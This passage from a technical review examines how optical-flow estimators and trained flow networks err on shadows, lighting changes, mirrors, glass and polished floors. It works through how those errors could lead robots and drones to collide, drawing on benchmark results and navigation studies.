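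Skipping the flow estimate does not avoid this problem. Horn and Fang compute time to contact from how brightness varies across a whole region and over time, without first estimating a flow vector for each pixel, but their method still assumes that each point on a surface stays equally bright from frame to frame. When they filmed toy cars in stop motion, moving the car or the camera by a known amount between frames, the automatic exposure and focus of ordinary digital cameras disturbed the results.

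A uniform change in brightness is fairly easy to cancel. Adding 10 grey levels to every pixel leaves the differences between neighbouring pixels unchanged, so an estimator can compare those differences instead of raw brightness. Ge notes that these methods are usually somewhat less sensitive to motion.

Shadows are harder, since a shadow darkens only part of the floor and its edge is a real pattern that moves across the image. Shadows are also hard to add to existing test images. Oei and colleagues could brighten, blur or add rain to finished frames, but they left out moving lights, which would require rendering each scene again. Ge used a phone on a tripod to film moving shadows cast by a torch in a living room and the shadows of leaves on grass and pavement outdoors. Neither the camera nor any surface of interest moved between the chosen frames, so the true flow of the surfaces was zero,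 but several of the trained networks still produced substantial flow.

A vehicle's own shadow can also mislead optical flow. In sunlight the shadow moves at the same speed as the vehicle, so its edge has zero flow in the image, as an infinitely distant object would, while the floor moves past. Under a lamp the shadow can move faster than the vehicle. After a robot half a metre tall passes beneath a lamp 3 metres up, the tip of its shadow moves at 3 / (3 − 0.5) = 1.2 times the robot's speed, so the tip drifts up the image towards the horizon while marks on the floor move down.

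### A floor that shows the ceiling

Polished linoleum can mislead the robot even when the estimator measures optical flow correctly. A flat mirror forms a virtual image of each object, as far behind the mirror as the object is in front of it. Horn and Schunck observed that reflections move with the velocity of this virtual image, not that of the reflecting surface.

If the robot's camera is 0.5 metres above the floor and a lamp is 3 metres above the floor, the lamp's reflection lies 3 metres below the floor and 3.5 metres below the camera. Along the line of sight to the reflection, the reflected lamp is therefore 3.5/0.5 = 7 times as deep as the floor. The floor and the reflection are both at rest, so they have the same velocity relative to the camera, and the reflection's flow is one-seventh of the flow the floor would have at that pixel.

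*Honeybees' Speed Depends on Dorsal as Well as Lateral, Ventral and Frontal* gives the flow at right angles to the direction of travel as speed divided by distance. For a camera looking straight down and moving at 0.7 metres per second, a floor 0.5 metres below should flow at 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 radians per second. The lamp's reflection, which appears 3.5 metres below, flows at 0.7/3.5 = 0.2 radians per second. If a robot has its true speed and uses the reflection's flow to compute the floor's distance, it will place the floor 3.5 metres down, as if there were a pit. If a drone has its true height and uses the same flow to compute its speed, it will get one-seventh of the true value.

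The factor depends on the height of the reflected point. It is 3 for a door handle 1 metre above the floor and 1.2 for the top of a skirting board at 10 centimetres. Where a chair leg touches the floor, the leg meets its reflection and the factor is 1. The flow from a perfectly polished floor therefore matches the flow from an upside-down room beneath it.

The lamp's reflection looks much the same from one frame to the next, so brightness constancy holds quite well for it. Constancy fails for the linoleum, because each point on the floor brightens as the reflection passes over it and then dims. This is why Horn and Fang list shiny surfaces among the exceptions to constancy. An estimator that followed patterns of brightness better would only measure the one-seventh more precisely.

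A real floor usually shows its own scuffs and printed grain as well as a reflection. The marks move with the floor but the reflection moves differently, so the same part of the picture can contain two motions. How strongly the reflection shows over the marks depends on the viewing angle. Linoleum, for example, reflects only a few per cent of the light when seen from directly above, but far more at a shallow angle. A low robot looking ahead sees the floor at a shallow angle, so reflections can be strongest in the part of the floor it is about to reach.

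Biologists widely accept that honeybees use the optical flow of the ground to control their height. In *Floor and ceiling mirror configurations to study altitude control in honeybees*, Serres, Morice and colleagues (2022) used mirrors to change or cancel that flow. According to an account by Aix-Marseille University, they trained bees to fly through a tunnel, then replaced parts of the floor or ceiling with mirrors so that the ground appeared twice as far down or infinitely deep. Without the flow of the ground, the bees fell onto the mirror or bounced off it. A bee's control system differs from a robot's, but the experiment shows that the geometry of reflections alone can make a flyer with working eyes crash.

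Curved surfaces usually cause smaller depth errors than flat ones. A convex mirror forms the image of a distant lamp about half its radius behind its surface, so the highlight on a chrome ball of 6 centimetres radius appears only about 3 centimetres too deep. The highlight slides over the ball as the camera moves, but its flow still gives nearly the right distance. For gently curved surfaces, such as the side of a car, the error is between those of the ball and the flat floor.

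### A mirror straight ahead

Now let the robot drive straight at a mirrored wall, 1 metre away, at 1 metre per second. It has 1 second left. What it computes depends on which part of the picture it uses:

| What the camera follows | Apparent distance | Closing speed | Time to contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mirror's frame, or a smudge on the glass | 1 m | 1 m/s | 1 s |
| The robot's own reflection | 2 m | 2 m/s | 1 s |
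| The reflection of a cabinet 3 m from the mirror | 4 m | 1 m/s | 4 s |
| The reflection of a person 3 m from the mirror, walking towards it at 1 m/s | 4 m | 2 m/s | 2 s |
| The same reflection when the person walks away from the mirror at 1 m/s | 4 m | 0 | no contact |

The robot's own reflection happens to give the right time to impact, because it is always twice as far away as the mirror and approaches twice as fast. The cabinet's reflection gives a time that is 3 seconds too long at every distance, so the reading is still 3 seconds when the robot hits the mirror.

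Averaging over the image only partly helps. Horn and Fang's direct method fits a single value of 1/τ to a whole region, which is in effect an average weighted toward high-contrast parts. If the reflections of the robot and the cabinet had equal weight, the method would give (1 + ¼)/2 = 0.625 per second, or 1.6 seconds to contact. That might be enough warning for a robot that brakes early, but the weights, and so the estimate, depend on what is in the room.

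### Blank surfaces take their motion from their borders

On a clean white wall, all three terms of the brightness equation are zero, so any flow satisfies it and only the smoothness assumption constrains the estimate. Horn and Schunck's method sets the flow at each blank point to the average of the estimates around it, and repeating the calculation spreads values inward from the border of the blank region. Horn and Schunck advise using more iterations than there are pixels across the largest region the method has to fill.

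Filling in works very well if the border belongs to the same surface. When a robot approaches a flat wall head-on, the true flow increases in proportion to the distance from the focus of expansion, and the method recovers exactly this pattern from correct values along the wall's edges. But when the border belongs to another object, such as a pipe in front of a blank wall, the pipe's faster flow spreads over the wall and makes it seem too close.

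On a glossy but featureless floor, the most visible edges may be those of reflected lamps. The slow flow at these edges then spreads over the linoleum between them, and the false pit grows well beyond the reflections. A lamp bright enough to saturate the camera adds another blank patch, because all contrast inside it is lost. Trained networks fill in blank areas by learned rules that nobody has written down, so their output there is harder to predict.

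### Glass puts two motions in one pixel

A window both transmits and reflects light, so the camera records the sum of two images. Suppose the robot drives down the middle of a corridor 2 metres wide, with a glass office wall on one side and a poster on the opposite wall. The glass is 1 metre from the camera, the reflected poster appears 3 metres away, and a desk in the office is 6 metres away. If the glass would move 6 pixels per frame in the image, the poster's reflection moves 2 pixels and the desk moves 1.

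Let *a* be the brightness slope that the desk contributes at some pixel and *b* the slope that the poster contributes. The total slope is *a* + *b*, the brightness changes by −(*a* + 2*b*), and the equation for horizontal motion gives

$$u = \frac{a + 2b}{a + b}$$

With *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, the result is 1.2 pixels, which matches neither object's motion. With *a* = 4 and *b* = −3, which happens where one pattern gets brighter and the other darker, the result is −2 pixels, so the picture seems to move backwards although nothing in the scene does. Smoothing over neighbouring pixels may suppress such extreme values, but it cannot recover the pane's own motion of 6 pixels, which only the frame, a sticker or some dust would show.

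Wen, Liang and Deng (2024), in *LayeredFlow*, conclude that a single vector per pixel is the wrong output for transparent objects. They propose multi-layer optical flow, in which the estimator returns a vector for each visible surface along a pixel's line of sight. To obtain true values, they stuck printed markers on real objects, including objects behind glass, and photographed the scene before and after rearranging it. They also photographed both arrangements without the markers to provide the test images. When computing the true flow for their rendered training images, they switched off reflected rays so that reflections would not count as surfaces. In the corridor, the correct list would contain vectors for the pane and the desk but not the poster. A robot needs the pane's vector to avoid the glass, but a conventional estimator may correctly return the desk's motion and omit the pane's.

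Lighting can change which pattern dominates. *Glass Surface Detection* (2025) is based on the observation that the light in front of a pane usually differs in strength from the light behind it, which affects the reflections a camera can see. The method compares a picture taken with flash to one taken without, and uses changes in the reflections to locate glass. The difference in light should also affect optical flow. When someone turns off the office lights in the evening, the glass wall becomes mostly a mirror, and the estimated flow may switch from the desk's motion to the poster's, even though neither the robot's motion nor the pane has changed.

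The slower motion seen in a pane or mirror can also help detect it. Lu, Huang and Yan (2026), in *MVGD-Net*, observe that things reflected in glass or seen through it appear farther away than the glass, and so move more slowly than opaque parts of the same wall. They feed flow maps from RAFT, a widely used flow network, into a second network that learns to outline glass from this mismatch. The usefulness of this cue suggests that RAFT often follows the reflected or transmitted scene, at least in videos like theirs. *Effective Video Mirror Detection with Inconsistent Motion Cues* applies the cue to mirrors. The cue disappears when a robot drives straight at its own reflection, which expands at the same rate as the mirror's frame.

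A mismatch in motion alone cannot prove that glass is present. Desks seen through an open doorway appear to move as slowly as desks seen through a closed glass door, and the flow jumps at the frame in both cases. Lu and colleagues therefore first estimate a rough outline of the glass from the image's appearance, then discard mismatches outside it. Deciding whether the robot can drive through then depends on faint signs such as a reflection, a handle or a smear on the pane.

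## How badly do trained optical-flow networks fail on such surfaces?

The classical equations suggest where a flow estimate will go wrong, but only tests can show how often current trained networks fail. Wen and colleagues ran the most relevant test, on photographs of real glass, metal and other difficult objects. RAFT's error exceeded 5 pixels at 49% of points on transparent surfaces, 33% on reflective ones and 24% on matte ones.

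### How a flow network finds motion

Safadoust, Tosi and colleagues (2026), in *FlowIt*, describe a recent network whose main parts are typical. An encoder first turns each frame into a grid of features, with one list of numbers for every block of 4 by 4 pixels. The list describes what the block and its surroundings look like. The network then compares every block *p* of the first frame with every block *q* of the second:

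$$C(p,q) = g_1(p)\cdot g_2(q)$$

Here *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the features of the two frames, and a high score *C* means the blocks look alike. A frame of 960 by 540 pixels has 32,400 blocks, so the full table of matches has more than a billion scores. Many networks use coarser blocks to save memory.

The best match for a scuff mark on the linoleum gives a first estimate of its motion. A second part of the network then corrects the estimated flow *F* several times, using the scores near the current estimate:

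$$F_{k+1} = F_k + \Delta F_k$$

On rendered test images, the smallest version of FlowIt had a mean endpoint error (the average distance between the estimated and true flow vectors) of 1.62 pixels without any of these corrections, 0.69 after one and 0.62 after three. Two more brought no clear gain.

Refinement also partly replaces the classical smoothness assumption. FlowIt estimates how reliable each match is and spreads motion from reliable areas into doubtful ones. This helps on a blank wall, but on a polished floor the matches that seem most reliable may be reflected lamps, which look almost the same in both frames. The score measures only how alike two blocks look, and blocks can look alike without showing the same surface.

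### Why networks learn from synthetic images

Optical-flow networks are trained to match the true flow, so training requires the true flow for a great many pairs of images. Rendering software can calculate it for every pixel. For real video, people need hours to mark just tens of points in a few seconds of footage, according to *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models* (Reijalt, Gielisse and colleagues, 2026).

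Instruments can replace some of this labour. In KITTI, a widely used set of recordings from a car, the flow of static surroundings comes from laser distance measurements and the flow of moving cars from fitted 3D models. But measurements that time reflected light are unreliable on shiny and transparent surfaces, as Wen and colleagues point out, so the method works worst on the surfaces where flow networks most need real examples.

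Most networks first train on FlyingChairs, in which rendered chairs slide across photographs, and FlyingThings3D, in which everyday objects move in three dimensions. Many then train on a mixture that includes frames from the animated film Sintel and some real driving scenes. Matte objects greatly outnumber shiny and transparent ones in most such datasets, so networks have few examples from which to learn to tell a reflection from a mark on the floor.

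Better scores on the usual tests do not guarantee better accuracy on real video. Reijalt and colleagues compared many networks trained only on the chairs and the flying objects. Among those that beat RAFT on Sintel, KITTI and Spring (a more detailed animated film), accuracy on real footage had stagnated or fallen.

### Testing on real glass and metal

Wen and colleagues measured true flow using removable markers, each printed with a code, and software that locates the markers' four corners. Their benchmark, LayeredFlow, covers 360 objects in 185 scenes, from beakers and kitchen sinks to cars and glass walls, with 20 to 500 measured points per image pair. In the main test, the correct answer for a transparent object is the motion of the transparent surface itself.

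The table gives the share of points that RAFT misplaced by more than 5 pixels, followed by its mean endpoint error. The first row is for the original network, and the others are for versions the researchers fine-tuned. The images were scaled down to 960 by 540 pixels, a quarter of their original width, so 5 pixels here equal 20 in the original photograph.

| Further training of RAFT | Transparent | Reflective | Matte |
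|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1%, 20.1 px | 33.2%, 8.5 px | 24.4%, 10.8 px |
| Sintel only | 52.9%, 22.0 px | 37.1%, 8.9 px | 31.3%, 9.1 px |
| Synthetic glass and metal only | 45.7%, 18.5 px | 33.9%, 17.3 px | 28.9%, 14.7 px |
| Both together | 45.4%, 18.4 px | 33.0%, 11.7 px | 24.2%, 7.0 px |

The original RAFT got a quarter of the points wrong even on matte surfaces, so the test is hard whatever the material. One reason may be that people rearranged the scene between the two photographs, whereas a robot's camera takes perhaps 30 pictures a second, so there is less movement from one picture to the next. The differences between materials are therefore more informative than the absolute error rates.

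The difference between reflective and matte surfaces is only 9 percentage points, less than the geometry of a flat mirror might suggest. The reflective objects include pots, knives and cars, and many of these are curved, so their highlights move almost with the surface. A polished floor could well be harder than this average implies.

When Wen and colleagues also scored RAFT on objects *behind* transparent surfaces, it misplaced only 15.6% of the points by more than 5 pixels. This helps to explain its errors on glass, because RAFT evidently often finds the motion behind the glass and misses that of the glass itself.

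### What training on synthetic glass and metal achieved

The researchers rendered 60,000 training images from 30 artist-made indoor scenes. They varied the lamps at random, turned some objects into glass or metal, and added others, such as bottles and windows. Because they retrained on better synthetic data rather than on real data, the results show how much a simulator's missing materials contribute to the errors.

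Adding these images to Sintel lowered the share of transparent points misplaced by more than 5 pixels from 49.1% to 45.4%. More training alone can't explain the improvement, since further training on Sintel by itself raised the share to 52.9%. Still, the improvement is modest for images made specifically to teach the network about glass.

On reflective surfaces, the same mixture raised the mean error from 8.5 to 11.7 pixels, while the share of badly misplaced points barely changed, from 33.2% to 33.0%. If the other two-thirds of the points stayed about as accurate as before, the errors in the bad third must have grown by roughly 10 pixels on average. This would hardly affect a system that could recognise and discard flow vectors with large errors, but one that averages over the image would get a worse result.

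Wen and colleagues conclude that the training improves performance on difficult objects without compromising it on matte ones, but their figures only partly support this. The mean error on matte points fell from 10.8 to 7.0 pixels, but the share of those points misplaced by more than 3 pixels rose from 27.6% to 31.2%.

The results also depend on image size. When the image width was halved again, training on glass and metal alone worked better than training on the mixture. It reduced the share of bad reflective points from 24.6% to 20.6% and the mean error on reflective points from 5.6 to 5.2 pixels. (A threshold of 5 pixels is twice as lenient on an image half as wide.) The mixture still raised that mean error, though only from 5.6 to 6.2 pixels. The first table therefore does not show that synthetic metal always makes reflections harder.

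At the smaller size, the fine-tuned networks were probably chosen and scored on the same images, which would make the training look somewhat better than it is. Wen and colleagues reported results for the version of each network that did best on the benchmark's validation images, which are meant for choosing a version and not for the final score. Safadoust and colleagues later published results on the validation images at the smaller size, and their figures for the original RAFT exactly match those of Wen and colleagues.

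### Do newer networks do better?

The best successors to RAFT, which dates from 2020, make fewer errors on LayeredFlow, but the improvement is smaller than on ordinary images. Safadoust and colleagues tested networks trained without LayeredFlow images, at the smaller size and with all materials pooled. About four-fifths of the benchmark's points lie on transparent surfaces, so the pooled figures mostly measure performance on glass and clear plastic.

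| Network | Points off by more than 5 px | Mean endpoint error |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 36.2% | 9.4 px |
| SEA-RAFT, large | 34.8% | 11.0 px |
| FlowSeek, large | 31.6% | 8.3 px |
| FlowIt, extra large | 28.2% | 7.3 px |
| RAFT, fine-tuned on synthetic glass and metal | 29.5% | 7.1 px |

The last row comes from Wen and colleagues. The largest FlowIt's error is 47% lower than RAFT's on the simpler version of Sintel's test images, but only 23% lower on LayeredFlow. Not every newer network is an improvement, since one version of WAFT, a network from 2025, misplaced 40.9% of the points.

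The old network with extra training on glass and metal comes close to the best new one without that training. Wen and colleagues probably chose their version in a way that makes the old network look slightly better than it is, but the comparison still suggests that much of the problem comes from the training images. A newer network trained on the same glass and metal might do better than either.

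Knowledge of depth also seems to help. *FlowSeek* (2025) combines a flow network with a depth foundation model, a large network trained beforehand to estimate distance from images, and reports large improvements on most measures for transparent and reflective regions. The depth model may have learned that a frame with a handle usually holds a pane, which cannot be learned from matching alone. *Learning Optical Flow with Task-Oriented Feature Adaptation* (2026) instead adjusts the features to make them easier to match. It shows example images in which the flow on transparent objects looks better, but selected examples are weaker evidence than error counts.

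Glass can put two motions in one pixel, and better matching cannot solve that problem. *EvReflection* (2026) derives from brightness constancy that a single flow field cannot capture both motions. Wen and colleagues proposed multi-layer flow as one answer. They gave RAFT four outputs and trained it on their rendered glass and metal together with Sintel. For points on the second surface along the line of sight, 63.6% of the predictions were still off by more than 5 pixels or had the wrong number of surfaces.

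### What happens when the light changes

Lighting needs a separate test, because it can create false motion on a perfectly matte wall. RobustSpring, the benchmark by Oei and colleagues, applies 20 kinds of disturbance to frames from Spring. It compares a network's flow *f*(*I*) on the clean images with its flow *f*(*I*ᶜ) on the disturbed ones, averaged over the pixels Ω:

$$R = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}\big\|f_i(I)-f_i(I^c)\big\|$$

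A low *R* means that the output is stable but not necessarily accurate, since a network that always predicted no motion would get the best possible score, zero.

Brightening hardly affects the result. The flow from SEA-RAFT, a faster successor to RAFT, changed by 0.21 pixels on average, and RAFT's by 0.92. For each of the nine networks tested, the change was smaller than the network's ordinary error on clean images. Rain had a far larger effect, changing SEA-RAFT's flow by 16.7 pixels and RAFT's by 42.4. (Oei and colleagues state that they used no network fine-tuned on Spring, but their list of versions includes a Spring-trained SEA-RAFT, so its scores may be too favourable.)

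The brightness result is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers added the same constant, about 100 grey levels out of 255, to every pixel of *both* frames. Except where bright pixels reach the maximum, this changes neither the slopes within a frame nor the difference between frames, so even the classical equation would give the same flow. The test shows that networks work on uniformly brighter images, but not that they can cope with a camera that changes its exposure between frames.

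Rain differs because the drops move through the scene in three dimensions. Their streaks cover about 90% of the pixels, but excluding those pixels changed the scores by no more than 5%, so the flow was about as disturbed where no drop was visible. The networks spread the motion of the drops over the background, much as a classical estimator spreads the motion of a pipe over the blank wall behind it. The more accurate networks kept more of the error close to the drops.

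RobustSpring doesn't cover glare, coloured lights or moving lights. Ge's bachelor's thesis from Delft covers part of this gap with real video in which only the light moved. The correct flow is therefore zero, and any estimated flow of more than 3 pixels counts as a bad error. The table gives the mean error, with the share of pixels with bad errors in brackets.

| Change of light | RAFT | SEA-RAFT | GMFlow | FlowDiffuser |
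|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare in the lens | 0.3 px (0.1%) | 0.3 px (0.6%) | 3.0 px (5.4%) | 0.4 px (0.4%) |
| Moving shadows indoors | 13.4 px (14.4%) | 4.1 px (14.9%) | 7.2 px (34.9%) | 28.6 px (42.8%) |
| Lamps switched or dimmed | 12.2 px (16.4%) | 6.8 px (13.2%) | 4.4 px (28.7%) | 22.9 px (30.9%) |
| Leaf shadows outdoors | 1.9 px (3.0%) | 1.5 px (3.3%) | 2.6 px (7.2%) | 3.9 px (6.2%) |

When the lamps changed, RAFT got fewer pixels wrong than GMFlow, but its errors were much larger. Its mean error was 12.2 pixels, which implies that its badly wrong pixels were off by about 60 pixels or more on average. Ge describes RAFT as the most stable network in this case, although SEA-RAFT did better on both measures.

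The small errors under glare do not establish how well networks handle a shiny floor, because Ge made the glare by holding a torch just outside the picture until rings appeared in the lens, which is quite unlike a lamp's reflection sliding across linoleum. The indoor results also come from one corner of one living room, with 20 pairs of frames for each condition. The four networks were trained on different data, so the table can't show which design is best.

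Reijalt and colleagues continued this work with 250 pairs of images of still scenes in which the lighting, shadows or glare changed. Networks that did well on these pairs also tended to do well on a separate set of real videos (a rank correlation of 0.75), so resistance to false motion seems to matter outside the living room too. But among the best networks, those strongest on large movements tended to be weaker under changing light. A network chosen for fast driving might therefore be more prone to detecting false motion when shadows change.

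They also complicate Ge's explanation that SEA-RAFT does well because its training data is varied. Across all the networks they compared, adding more synthetic data did not reliably improve accuracy. One of their examples is still consistent with Ge's explanation. A small SEA-RAFT trained only on the chairs and flying objects, without the varied data, predicted motion after a drastic change of light, while GMA, an older network with the same training, predicted almost none.

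### How much of the classical account of lighting holds

The classical account is right that moving shadows are a hazard, because a network built to match patterns can follow a shadow's edge just as the older methods do. It is also right that adding the same constant to both frames is harmless.

It is much less useful for predicting how large an error will be. Once the smoothing is fixed, an engineer can use the classical equation to calculate the false motion from the two frames. But the four networks, given the same frames of switched lamps, produced mean errors between 4.4 and 22.9 pixels. A network's error depends on what it learned as well as on the scene, so an engineer has to measure it for the network that will run on the robot.

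It is still unclear whether trained networks fail in the simplest classical case, where a pale notice seems to approach when the camera lengthens its exposure. Training with random changes in brightness and contrast may have taught many networks to ignore such a change. RobustSpring brightens both frames equally, and switching a lamp in a living room also changes the shadows, so neither test isolates the effect of a change in exposure between frames.

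## When do these errors lead a vehicle or robot to collide?

A wrong flow estimate leads to a collision only if it worsens the vehicle's commands for long enough to use up the free space ahead. When a pale notice seems to grow because the camera has lengthened its exposure, the parcel robot may brake for a moment and then drive on. If its flow estimate follows the desks behind a glass door instead of the door itself, the estimate stays wrong all the way to the door, and the robot hits it without braking.

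### From the flow field to a command

The simplest flow-based controllers use rules that fit on one line. To stay in the middle of a corridor, the robot compares the average flow on its left, *F*_L, with that on its right, *F*_R, and turns at the rate

$$\omega = k\,(F_L - F_R)$$

where *k* is a constant and a positive ω means a turn to the right. The nearer wall produces the larger flow, so the robot turns away from it. To avoid whatever lies ahead, the robot brakes when the time to contact τ falls below a fixed limit.

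Suppose a robot drives at speed *v* along a corridor 2 metres wide, at a distance *d* from the left wall. With matte walls, the flow at right angles to the direction of travel is *v*/*d* on the left and *v*/(2 − *d*) on the right. The two are equal at *d* = 1, in the middle. If the left wall is instead clean glass with a row of desks 5 metres behind it, and the estimator follows the desks, the flow on the left is *v*/(*d* + 5). The two sides then balance at *d* = −1.5, which is 1.5 metres behind the glass, so the robot hits the glass as it steers towards that point.

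With a mirror on the left, the estimator follows the reflection of the opposite wall, which appears 2 metres behind the mirror, so the two sides balance at *d* = 0, where the camera touches the mirror. Glass on both sides is less dangerous if the offices behind it look alike, because the balance point returns to the middle. But the correction for a small drift is 36 times weaker than between matte walls, because a drift of a few centimetres hardly changes a distance of 6 metres.

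Blank walls weaken the correction too. *How bumblebees use lateral and ventral optic flow cues for position control* compares flights through a 1.8-metre-wide tunnel with patterned walls and with plain grey ones. The bees strayed slightly more from side to side and flew more winding paths between the grey walls, even though the floor still had a pattern.

A robot travelling at 1 metre per second that brakes when its estimated time to collision falls to 2 seconds will brake 2 metres before a wooden door. If it approaches a clean glass door with a cabinet 3 metres behind it, the estimate never falls below 3 seconds, as with the reflected cabinet, so the robot does not brake. If a shelf stands half a metre behind the glass, the robot brakes 1.5 metres before the door, which is probably soon enough. Whether it hits the glass therefore depends on how far behind the door the nearest object stands.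 A limit of 5 seconds would prevent the collision at the door with the cabinet, but it would also make the robot brake 5 metres before every ordinary wall.

A polished floor matters most to a machine that steers by the image motion of the ground beneath it. *Honeybees' Speed Depends on Dorsal as Well as Lateral, Ventral and Frontal* reports that bees slow down where a tunnel narrows, and cites earlier evidence that they do so to keep the image motion of the walls constant. Suppose a drone flies at a constant speed *v* and adjusts its height to keep the image motion below it at *v*/0.5, the value for a height of 0.5 metres above an ordinary floor. Over a polished floor that reflects a ceiling 3 metres high, the image motion at height *h* is *v*/(*h* + 3). This is below the target at every height, so the drone descends until it touches the floor, much as the bees in the mirror experiment did.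 A drone that instead stayed at 0.5 metres and adjusted its speed would accelerate to seven times the intended speed.

Engineers can filter out brief errors by having the robot brake only after, say, five consecutive frames with a low time to contact. At 30 frames per second, this delays braking by a sixth of a second, in which a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 17 centimetres. The filter helps with errors caused by a flickering lamp, but not with those caused by glass, because they persist.

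### A drone that learned to steer by flow

Hand-written rules also struggle on ordinary surfaces. In *Seeing Through Pixel Motion*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note that computing time to contact from the focus of expansion is accurate only when the scene is static and the camera moves without turning. They replaced the rules with a neural network and flew a racing drone through woods using a single camera.

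The drone sends its video by radio to a laptop, where NeuFlow, a fast flow network, estimates the flow between each frame and the one before. Software then shrinks the flow field to a grid of 12 by 16 vectors. It also crops the centre of the full flow field and shrinks that separately, so the policy gets a coarse view of everything and a finer view of the middle. Hu and colleagues call this central flow attention. The policy, which keeps a memory of earlier frames, outputs an acceleration, and a conventional controller carries it out. The drone also turns to face its direction of flight, which keeps the path ahead in the finer view.

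This design addresses the problem that flow is weakest in the direction the drone is heading. At the focus of expansion, flow is zero at any depth. If a drone flies at 6 metres per second straight towards an obstacle 2 metres wide, filming at 30 frames per second with a focal length of 500 pixels, the obstacle's edges move by about 2.8 pixels per frame when it is 6 metres away and 1.2 pixels when it is 9 metres away. Points nearer its centre move less. An error of a pixel or two can therefore hide the difference between an obstacle one second away and one a second and a half away.

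Turning causes a separate problem, because the flow it adds can cancel that of a nearby obstacle or make a distant one look close.

Hu and colleagues trained the policy in a differentiable simulator, in which every step of the flight is a formula, so software can use the chain rule to calculate how a small change in each network parameter would change the result of the whole flight. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss

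$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_v + 2\,\mathcal{L}_c + 0.015\,\mathcal{L}_a + 0.003\,\mathcal{L}_j$$

The terms penalise departures from the target velocity, closeness to obstacles, strong acceleration and abrupt changes in acceleration. The main part of the obstacle term is, at each time step,

$$v^c \max\big(1-(d-r),\,0\big)^2$$

where *d* is the distance to the nearest obstacle, *r* is the drone's radius and *v*ᶜ is its speed towards the obstacle. With half a metre to spare, the penalty is 1 at 4 metres per second and 0.5 at 2 metres per second.

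The researchers reduced the influence of later losses on earlier actions as the time between them grew. Without this reduction, training also changed actions the drone had taken before an obstacle came into view, and the drone became so cautious that it sometimes backed away from its starting point. Training with the reduction took about two hours on one graphics card.

The simulator can produce more than 350,000 frames per second because it has no textures or lamps. For each pixel, it finds the nearest surface along the line of sight and calculates where that point will appear in the next frame. The optical flow used in training therefore always matches the true motion of the nearest surface. A glass door added to the simulator would produce the same flow as a brick wall, so the policy would learn to avoid it using flow that a real camera would not provide.

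### What perfect flow in training leaves out

Hu and colleagues tested the policy in a simulated forest that it had not trained in. At 8 metres per second, it succeeded in 18 of 20 runs (90%) with the true flow and 12 of 20 (60%) with NeuFlow's estimates. They attribute the drop to the large image movements at that speed, which make flow harder to estimate. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide in about one in 15 such comparisons. Still, the policy and forest were the same in both conditions, so this is the most direct evidence that flow errors make a vehicle fail more often.

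The policy then flew a real drone, without further training, through dense and sparse woods and cluttered rooms at up to 6 metres per second. Hu and colleagues do not report how many flights they made or how many crashed, so the flights show that the method can work but not how often. They acknowledge failures at high speed near the focus of expansion and during strong rotation. They describe no test with glass, mirrors or a polished floor.

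The coarse grid probably helps with small reflections. A policy with a larger network and a finer grid of 96 by 128 vectors did no better, and Hu and colleagues suggest that averaging makes the small policy less sensitive to errors in the flow. If a reflected lamp covers a tenth of a grid cell, averaging dilutes its false motion. But a glass door fills many neighbouring cells with the same error, so averaging does not reduce it.

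No published experiment appears to link a reflective surface, the flow error it causes and a resulting collision. Wen and colleagues measured flow errors on real glass and metal but did not use a vehicle. Hu and colleagues varied flow quality and counted successes but did not test reflective surfaces. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* counts failures with mirrors but does not measure flow. The crashes into glass described above are calculated, and a real robot may have other sensors that prevent them. A direct test would drive the same robot toward the same glass door twice, first with the glass clear and then with it covered in matte film, and record the true flow, the estimated flow and the robot's command each time.

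Giving a policy intermediate quantities such as flow and depth keeps it from seeing the simulator's unrealistic textures. But if the simulator supplies perfect values, the policy never trains with the estimator's errors.

NAVER LABS Europe, a research laboratory in France, trained a navigation policy entirely in simulation and reports almost perfect results in real buildings. Its robot has a colour camera and four depth cameras, and software converts the depth images into a scan of distances to the nearest obstacles. The policy did not use the colour camera at all. When the researchers forced a policy to use that camera, it still navigated very well in simulation, but its success on the real robot dropped to zero, and it soon began repeating the same behaviour.

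Training a policy on imperfect values reduces the harm from these errors. Müller and colleagues did this by giving their policy the actual output of a segmentation network. But the policy then learns to handle only the errors in its training data. If no simulated scene has a glass door, the policy never learns to handle an estimator that misses one.

### Does depth escape the problem?

Sadek, Bono and colleagues (2021) provided some of the earliest evidence from real buildings in *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots*. They trained policies on colour and depth images in a simulator, then ran them without further training on a small wheeled robot in a furnished 19th-century castle and a modern office. Glass fronts and mirrors made the robot's sensors fail, its wheels slid on slippery floors, and it bumped into thick carpets. The table shows the share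 of runs in which it reached its goal.

| Simulated training | Castle, simulated | Castle, real | Office, simulated | Office, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 other scenes | 73% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| A 3D scan of the same building | 100% | 73% | 70% | 80% |
| The other scenes, then the scan | 100% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only 10 or 11 runs, so one run changes it by 9 or 10 percentage points. In two of the six comparisons, the robot did better in the real building than in the simulated one, so the smaller differences may not mean much. The policies with both kinds of training did best overall, even though their fine-tuning used only simulated scans. Sadek and colleagues do not separate the failures by surface, so we can't tell from their results how many the glass or mirrors caused.

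They also added artificial faults to the simulated castle. Most kinds of image noise barely lowered the success rate, but inaccurate motion lowered it at least as much as the move to the real building did. Mirrors can still be harmful, because their effect differs from that of image noise. Noise varies from pixel to pixel, so a network can average much of it away, while a mirror can produce a smooth, plausible depth image of a room that isn't there.

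A robot can also estimate depth from single colour pictures, without a depth sensor. In *Learning Vision-Based Omnidirectional Navigation*, Finke, Martis and colleagues (2026) built such a robot with four colour cameras. A version of the depth network Depth Anything V2 estimates the distance to every visible point in each picture. They fine-tuned this network on 24,499 colour pictures paired with measured depth. Most of the pictures showed warehouse scenes, such as loaded pallets and industrial trucks. After fine-tuning, the share of pixels with an estimated distance within a factor of 1.25 of the correct one more than doubled.

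The researchers trained the robot's policy in two stages. They first trained a "teacher" policy in simulation by reinforcement learning, using a simulated laser scanner that measures distances in one horizontal plane. They then trained a "student" policy to copy the teacher's commands from simulated depth images, which they had degraded with blur, distorted edges, wrong scale and other faults typical of estimated depth.

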